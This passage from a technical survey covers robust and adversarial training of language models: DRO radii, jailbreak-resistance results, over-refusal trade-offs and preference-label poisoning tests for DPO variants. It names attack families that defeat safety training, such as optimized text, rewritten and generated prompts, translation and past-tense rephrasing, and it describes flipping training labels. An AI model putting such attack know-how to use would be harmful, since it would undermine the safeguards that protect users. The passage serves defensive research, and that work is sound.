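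A "risk-aware" method does not always address harm. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, adds CVaR to DPO to control drift away from the reference model.

### Failures too rare to appear in training

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy produces it. With batches of 64 responses, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses appears about once every 156 steps. CVaR has the same problem, and it also discards most of the responses the policy produces.

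Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find these responses. Its target is the distribution

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-b\, r(x,y)}$$

which favors responses that have a low reward and that the policy might plausibly write. These are the weights that a KL adversary would give to responses if the loss were the negative reward, with $1/b$ as the temperature. The training combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a term that lowers the policy's probability of the responses the second model finds.

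In a small test with two-token outputs, where the exact probability of a bad output can be calculated, ordinary methods lowered that probability quickly and then leveled off. The new method kept lowering it, to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. With chat models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, the new method gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs, at least where bad outputs were already rare.

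Each training step takes roughly twice as much computation, so the new method got half as many policy updates in the main comparison. Where the KL penalty was weak and training was far from finished, ordinary training with the full number of updates did much better. The second model is also a hazard because it learns to produce harmful text and someone could steal it.

A similar idea can improve testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and corrects for the difference from the original. This method can estimate harm probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, about 95% of 500-response tests would contain no failures at that rate.

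### Adversarial training on prompts

Adversarial training changes the prompt to make a harmful response more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, combine two ways of changing it. A diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given response, first writes many new prompts for each harmful response. An adversary then perturbs the embeddings of those prompts. The training loss is

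$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\, \max_{\delta} \left[ \log \pi(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x+\delta) - \log \pi(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x+\delta) \right] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}$$

where the KL term keeps the model close to its original behavior on ordinary conversations. This resembles Wasserstein DRO, since the adversary moves the examples. But only the number of search steps limits the perturbation, so there is no fixed radius and no cost for distance as in the Wasserstein dual.

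The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior and kept the 16 that worked best on the untrained model, for 1,600 in all. They then tested Llama3-8B on 100 harmful behaviors with five kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of behaviors on which each attack succeeded. The last column gives the percentage of requests the model answered in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

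| Training | Optimized text | Automated rewriting | Random variations | Repeated requests | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Perturbed embeddings only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

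The combined method is much safer than either part alone and barely changes scores on general knowledge. But the share of harmless requests it answers is almost 20 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. If 100 attackers each tried all five methods on one behavior, and other users sent 1,000 harmless requests of this kind, the trained model would stop 64 more attackers than the untrained one and refuse 196 more harmless requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the blocked responses would have been and how common the two kinds of request are.

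On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded 93% of the time after training with perturbed embeddings only, and 18% of the time after training with both parts. The safer model also refused more harmless requests. It answered 46.4% of them, compared with 54.4% for the model trained with perturbed embeddings only and 74.8% for the model before this training.

A stronger KL term reduces over-refusal. When Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues varied its strength and the number of search steps, the combined method was more robust to generated prompts than earlier adversarial training at every level of compliance. The combined method was about as robust with compliance close to the original model's as the earlier methods were at their usual settings. Comparing methods at equal compliance is more informative than comparing attack success alone, because almost any method can lower attack success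 by refusing more. The compliance test also has to be absent from the model's training data. One competing defense answered 67.2% of the XSTest requests, but it had been trained on data that included XSTest.

### Protection against attacks outside the uncertainty set

An attacker can choose a method that the developer never thought of, so the uncertainty set will rarely contain the attacks that appear later. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues prove that if the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, the risk measured in training is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the true risk. If half of the real attacks are of a kind that the generator never produces, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5, and the bound allows an error as large as $M$, which is too loose to offer any protection.

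Protection can still transfer. The model in the second row of the table trained only on perturbed embeddings, which no user can type, yet four of the five attacks succeeded on at most 13% of behaviors. The success rate of random variations fell from 99% to zero. The fifth attack, generated prompts, still succeeded 88% of the time, perhaps because these prompts differ too much from those in the training set.

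The combined method's 32% on generated prompts is weaker evidence of transfer because the training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the attack. The harmful behaviors came from a different benchmark, so the result shows that protection carried over to new behaviors, but it doesn't show whether protection carries over to a new kind of attack. The paper's introduction cites translation and rephrasing in the past tense as simple changes that defeat safety training, but neither is among the five attacks.

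Zhao and colleagues' method also seemed to reduce the success of an optimized attack not used in training, but they tested only ten prompts. Some transfer to new attacks is common across these studies, but we can't predict from the training objective which attacks will be covered. Developers can measure transfer by testing on a whole kind of attack that they left out of training and model selection.

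### Collecting more data on the failing category

The usual way to fix a known weakness is to add training examples of it. In the example with two models, ERM selects model B when the harm category makes up more than about 1.7% of the data. Doubling the category's examples raises its share from 1% to 2%, so ERM then selects model B without a robust loss.

The model in the row for generated prompts only is close to a test of this remedy, because it trained on the new prompts without an adversary. The success rate of generated prompts fell from 98% to 23%, below the combined method's 32%, and the model answered 7 percentage points more of the harmless requests than the combined method did. Random variations still succeeded 88% of the time. In this experiment, more data protected against the attack it covered with less loss of helpfulness, while perturbing the embeddings protected against other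 attacks.

Robustness also depends on which data a developer adds. With compliance held equal, training on the 16 generated prompts per behavior that worked best against the undefended model stopped 78% of generated-prompt attacks. Training on the 16 that worked worst stopped 39%, less than the 46% stopped by training on a single effective prompt per behavior. Choosing the prompts on which the model fails is a form of worst-case selection, but it largely avoids the problem of noisy labels because every prompt is paired with a response already known to be harmful.

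Adding varied prompts didn't increase over-refusal. As the number of prompts per behavior rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed around 40%.

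## Choosing the radius and running a fair comparison

Most robust losses have a radius ρ, or a temperature or penalty with the same effect, though adding training examples involves none. The robust loss is the same as ERM when ρ = 0, and when ρ is large enough, the best model often scores all responses the same. A developer has to choose a useful value in between without seeing the deployment data, and then judge whether the robust model beats an ERM model trained and tuned with equal care.

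### Why theory rarely supplies a radius

Most theorems about the radius concern sampling error. They give a ρ just large enough for the uncertainty set to contain, with high probability, the distribution that generated the training data. For Wasserstein sets in $d$ dimensions, *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this radius shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ with $N$ examples, which is the best possible rate in general. In 10 dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. In 4,096 dimensions, increasing the data from one comparison to 400,000 shrinks the radius by 0.3%.

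For linear models, a radius that shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ is enough. Either way the radius vanishes as the data grow, so it can't cover a lasting shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, therefore study the loss on the deployment data itself. Let $D$ be the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions, and $L$ the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the input moves. Their upper bound on the excess loss of Wasserstein DRO amounts to

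$$L \max(0,\, D - \rho) + C(\rho) + \text{terms that don't depend on } \rho$$

where $C(\rho)$ is the cost of caution and grows with ρ. For ERM, the first term is $LD$ and there is no $C$. Raising ρ toward $D$ shrinks the first term, and raising it past $D$ only adds cost. The lowest point of an upper bound need not be the best radius, and a developer who doesn't know $D$ can't find it anyway. Li and colleagues conclude that without information about the shift, it is hard to set the radius in any principled way.

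Sometimes a developer knows roughly how large the shift will be. If a company expects one of its small markets to grow by 15 percentage points but can't tell which, a total variation radius of 0.15 over the market proportions describes the problem well. If the company knows which market will grow, it can reweight the data directly without an adversary. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends this idea to individual features, setting the radius from estimates of how likely each one is to shift. Such estimates are feasible for a table of ages and incomes, but nobody has them for the thousands of numbers in a prompt's embedding.

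Most researchers instead choose the radius through a wide search. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) lists 117 settings for KL-based DRO, with radii from 0.0001 to 0.99, and 138 for Wasserstein DRO, with radii up to 3. *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) reports that one setting often did best at all shift distances, although different settings were expected to win at different distances. The best setting may therefore have little to do with the size of the shift, and in practice a radius may act more like a general regularization strength than a distance.

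### Tuning without seeing the answer

Tuning on familiar comparisons tends to favor a small radius, because caution usually costs accuracy where nothing has shifted. Tuning on the shifted test data gives the answer away, since it selects whichever setting suits that particular shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. One of their datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of digits whose color predicts the label differently in each domain. The table gives accuracy on an unseen domain, in percent, for ERM, group DRO and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain:

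| Method | Tuned on the training domains | Tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 70.2 |

IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points with test-domain tuning, but the lead disappears without it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the right-hand column a valid benchmark. They also argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

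Tuning on the test set can create an apparent gain even when the radius has no effect. Suppose ten radii are equally good, and each accuracy measurement has a standard error of 1 point. The best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Selection doesn't inflate the score of an ordinary baseline with a single setting.

The alternative is to tune on one shift and test on another. The creators of *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real shifts, did this for wildlife photos by using separate sets of camera traps for training, tuning and testing. A developer with preference data from several countries could proceed as follows:

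1. Set aside some countries for tuning and others for the final test.
2. Check that the shift matters. Train one ordinary model without data from the test countries and another with some of it mixed in, then compare them on fresh comparisons from those countries. If they score about the same, the new countries may simply be harder to predict, and a robust loss has little to recover.
3. Search over the same learning rates, stopping points and KL penalties for the ordinary and robust losses. Include ρ = 0 in the robust search.
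4. Choose each method's settings on the tuning countries.
5. Retrain with new random seeds and run the final test once.

The second step, which comes from *WILDS*, is to measure how much the shift lowers performance. One of its tasks is to detect heads of wheat in North American photos. A model trained on photos from other regions scored 49.6%, and adding some of the North American photos to the training data raised the score to 63.3%. The shift therefore lowered the score by about 14 points.

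With few groups, a developer can hold out each one in turn and average the results. This works only if the held-out groups differ from the rest in roughly the way future users will. On Colored MNIST, choosing settings this way lowered ERM's accuracy from 52.0% to 34.2%. On the other six datasets, it lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on average.

Held-out groups can also show whether the radius ρ is large enough. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius for a purchasing problem by how often the worst-case loss from training is at least as high as the actual loss on fresh batches. A developer could run the same check on each held-out country. A huge radius will usually pass, so passing doesn't show that the robust model is better than the ordinary one.

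Simulated shifts, such as replacing words with synonyms, are easy to create and show whether a method works on the problem it was built for. Their weakness is that the same person often designs both the method and the shift.

The number of runs and the size of the test set both limit how small a difference between methods an experiment can detect. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.6 points with three seeds per method and 0.9 with ten. Extra seeds don't reduce the error from a small test set. If two models disagree on 10% of the test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point with 1,000 pairs and half a point with 4,000.

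### Ordinary baselines to beat

A robust loss changes several things at once, including how soon the model learns hard cases, how large its margins grow and how far it moves from the reference policy. Each baseline in the table produces one of these changes without an adversary.

| Ordinary baseline | Why the robust loss has to beat it |
|---|---|
| Early stopping, with several checkpoints and learning rates | Extra weight makes a model learn hard cases sooner, so a robust loss can lead only because ordinary training is unfinished. An ordinary model that has trained for too long also makes almost any regularizer look good. |
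| Balanced sampling of groups | It corrects for group size. Only a gain beyond it can come from the adversary's response to each group's loss. |
| Label smoothing | It limits margins and is nearly identical to training against an adversary that flips labels. |
| A tuned KL penalty, or a tuned β in DPO | Robust losses often shrink margins, which keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. A higher β does so too. |

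Each method should also get the same amount of tuning. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) gives each method a search at least as wide as the one in its original paper, and tries to use similar ranges for shared settings such as the learning rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method 20 random trials and repeated the whole study three times, including the search, so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky search.

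### Robust methods against tuned ERM

Under those conditions, no method that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested beat ERM's average by more than a point on the seven image datasets of DomainBed, their test suite. With tuning on the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and group DRO 65.5%. ERM still led with tuning on the test domain, by 68.9% to 68.4%.

In *WILDS*, group DRO scored below ERM on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was CivilComments, the toxicity dataset, where group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Two other methods reached about 66% there, and *WILDS* attributes their gains to an implementation that sampled the minority group more often. Balanced sampling may therefore account for about 10 of group DRO's 14 points, and it matched group DRO on this dataset in later tests by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues.

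These benchmarks mostly test on domains absent from training, such as new hospitals or cameras. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of known groups, so its failures on these benchmarks have little relevance to a company that already has data from every group it will serve. They are more relevant to a company entering a new country.

Newer results on tabular data are similar. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods that don't use true group labels on five datasets:

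| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| Neural network, CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Neural network, chi-squared DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Neural network, KL DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 |
| XGBoost, an ordinary decision-tree method | 72.9 | 46.0 |

Chi-squared DRO has the highest worst-group accuracy, about 3 points above ERM, but its average accuracy is 2 points below ERM's. XGBoost improves on the ERM network on both measures without a robust loss, so the choice of model matters about as much as the choice of loss.

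### TPO, a method with three adversaries

Jian and Yang's TPO paper of October 2026 tests several robust versions of DPO on the same data. Their own method combines the prompt and label adversaries described earlier with group weights, and gives each part its own radius:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{w} \; \sum_g w_g\, \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \max_{\delta} \left[ \ell_{\text{flip}}(z_i, \delta; \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2 \right]$$

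The group weights $w$ may differ from the training proportions by a total variation distance of at most $\rho_{\text{group}}$. The perturbation $\delta$ moves a prompt's embedding and has a squared length of at most $2\rho_{\text{prompt}}$. $\ell_{\text{flip}}$ is the label-flip loss with radius $\rho_{\text{label}}$. When the prompt and label radii are zero, the method becomes group DRO with a limit on the weights.

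The main test uses the emotion dataset, with prompts made as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. For each prompt, Jian and Yang generated eight completions, scored them with a reward of 20% anger and 80% fear, and paired the best with the worst. They then simulated four shifts:

- **Group:** the shares of the six clusters that serve as groups change from 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3% to equal shares.
- **Prompt:** a synonym replaces at most one word per prompt, from a list of six words such as "happy" and "afraid".
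- **Preference:** the reward changes to 80% anger and 20% fear.
- **Combined:** all three apply at once.

The table ranks five of the seven methods they tested, where 1 is best. Each rank is an average over ten measures: average and worst-group accuracy, both without a shift and under each of the four shifts. The last column comes from a separate experiment and gives the average score on the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks.

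| Method | Rank, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Rank, LLaMA-3.2-1B | Leaderboard, LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 5.30 | 4.15 | 28.30 |
| WDPO | 3.20 | 5.80 | 28.00 |
| Dr. DPO | 6.50 | 7.00 | 28.95 |
| TPO, group adversary only | 5.25 | 3.50 | – |
| Full TPO | 1.10 | 1.20 | 28.77 |

Full TPO is clearly ahead on the emotion test. WDPO again beats ordinary DPO on Qwen but trails it on LLaMA, and standard deviations over three seeds suggest that much of this reversal is real. Under the prompt shift on Qwen, WDPO's accuracy averages 85.1 ± 0.2 and DPO's 83.2 ± 0.5. Under the preference shift on LLaMA, WDPO scores 85.3 ± 1.0 and DPO 86.9 ± 0.2.

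Under the group shift, the group adversary barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 76.15% to 76.76% on Qwen, about 0.6 standard errors, and from 83.44% to 83.39% on LLaMA. The test mixture gave the groups equal shares, which put it at a total variation distance of 0.32 from the training mixture. The largest group radius in the search was 0.2, so the test mixture lay outside the uncertainty set in every run.

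Worst-group accuracy is also noisier than its variation across training seeds would indicate. Changing the clusters' proportions shouldn't change a model's accuracy within any cluster, so the worst cluster's accuracy should be about the same with and without a group shift. For WDPO on Qwen, it was 84.1% without the shift and 78.9% with it. That gap probably comes from which comparisons were sampled into each test set, and rerunning the training with new seeds wouldn't measure that source of noise.

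### Does each adversary protect against its own shift?

If the three adversaries worked as intended, each would help most against the shift it models. The table gives the change in average accuracy relative to ordinary DPO on Qwen, in points:

| Training | No shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group adversary only | −2.0 | +1.2 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Prompt adversary only | −0.9 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.1 |
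| Label adversary only | −1.2 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Full TPO | +0.1 | +2.8 | +2.3 | +2.5 |

The group adversary helps most against the group shift, but only slightly more than the other two adversaries. Against the preference shift, perturbing the prompts helps far more than flipping the labels. The prompt and label adversaries therefore look more like general regularizers than protection against particular shifts.

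Without a shift, each adversary alone lowers the score by 1 to 2 points, but oddly, all three together don't lower it. The size of the search may partly explain this. Jian and Yang chose settings by average accuracy on unshifted validation data, which is fair because it uses no information about the test shifts. But the published search grid has 640 combinations for full TPO and only five for the label adversary alone. They fixed β at 0.1 and the learning rate at $10^{-6}$, and they describe no search over either for ordinary DPO.

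Results on two larger models also raise doubts about the baseline:

| Model | DPO accuracy, no shift | TPO's gain, no shift | TPO's average gain over four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 86.9 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 78.6 | +1.1 | +4.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 88.8 | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 85.2 | +5.3 | +5.2 |

TPO helps the Qwen models mainly under distribution shift, as a robust method should. It helps the LLaMA models at least as much without a shift, so most of that gain can't come from protection against shift. In both families, ordinary DPO scores lower on the larger model, and TPO gains more where DPO is weaker. Jian and Yang suggest that weaker baselines leave more room for improvement. Training settings that suit the smaller models better would produce the same pattern. Tuning β and the learning rate for each model would show which explanation is right.

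### The poisoning and leaderboard tests

In the poisoning test, Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels and kept the test labels clean. One attack flips random pairs, and the other flips the pairs that the reward model separates most clearly. They used LLaMA-3.2-1B and turned off TPO's group and prompt adversaries.

Every method got worse as the share of flipped labels grew. rDPO did best against random flips, while TPO generally beat ordinary DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. Against the targeted attack, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at high ones. Limiting the margins plausibly helps there because it stops the model from becoming very confident in a wrong label.

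Each of the three robust methods got three candidate settings, which made the comparison fairer than in the main test. However, rDPO's settings only allowed for an assumed flip rate of up to 20%, half the highest actual rate, which may have hurt its results. Jian and Yang also chose the settings using clean validation labels, which someone with a poisoned dataset may not have.

The leaderboard experiment trained LLaMA-3.2-1B with four methods on the same data and schedule. Their average scores are within a point of each other and are reported without error bars. Dr. DPO ranked first here but last on the emotion test with the same model, so neither test alone is enough to decide which method is better. On the 8-billion-parameter model, full TPO at its best radius raised the IFEval score from 75.4% to 79.6%, but no other score rose by more than 1.2 points. The paper reports leaderboard results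 at several label radii for each model, and picking the best radius after seeing the scores overstates the gain.

Jian and Yang acknowledge that they have no principled rule for choosing the radii. In their sensitivity tests, changing the group radius had a mild effect, the benefit of a larger prompt radius leveled off quickly, and a label radius that was too large reduced accuracy.

### How much of KLDPO's gain a stronger baseline removes

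Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO runs also provide a stronger baseline for KLDPO than the one Xu and colleagues used. The two papers' scores appear to be on the same scale, since their DPO models with 1 billion parameters both average 28.3 over the six benchmarks. The training differed in almost every other respect:

| | Xu and colleagues | Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
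| Preference labels | ArmoRM, best against worst response | ArmoRM, best against worst response |
| β | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Epochs | 2 | 1 |

The next table gives KLDPO's lead in points over each paper's ordinary DPO. Ranges cover the two temperatures that Xu and colleagues report.

| Model and benchmark | Lead over Xu and colleagues' DPO | Lead over Jian and Yang's DPO |
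|---|---|---|
| 1B, IFEval | 5 to 8 | 2 to 5 |
| 3B, IFEval | 19 | 12.5 |
| 3B, MATH | 11 | −2.4 |
| 8B, IFEval | 10 to 13 | −3.4 to −0.4 |
| 8B, MATH | 19 to 21 | 2.5 to 4.5 |

On the 8B model, the stronger baseline removes the whole lead on IFEval and about 80 to 87% of the lead on MATH. On the 3B model, it removes the lead on MATH but only a third of the lead on IFEval.

The subtask scores also point to a problem with Xu and colleagues' 8B baseline. It solved 5% of the prealgebra problems, compared with 19% for their 1B DPO model and about 41% for KLDPO on the 8B model. Ordinary DPO may have changed how the model formats its answers, as well as damaging its ability. A plausible cause is the low β, which penalizes departures from the reference policy a tenth as strongly as Jian and Yang's setting.

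This comparison can't show how KLDPO would do in the other pipeline, where better prompts or settings might raise its scores too. WDPO is the only one of the two methods that both papers ran. On the 1B model, it beat DPO on IFEval by 1 to 4 points in Xu and colleagues' tests but lost by 3.4 points in Jian and Yang's rerun. Sahu and Wells's retest on HH-RLHF favored both WDPO and KLDPO by small margins.

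Xu and colleagues released their code, so anyone with enough computing power could rerun DPO and KLDPO on the 8B model with several values of β, starting with 0.1. If KLDPO still clearly beat the best DPO run, that would be much stronger evidence for the robust loss than the published 13-point lead.
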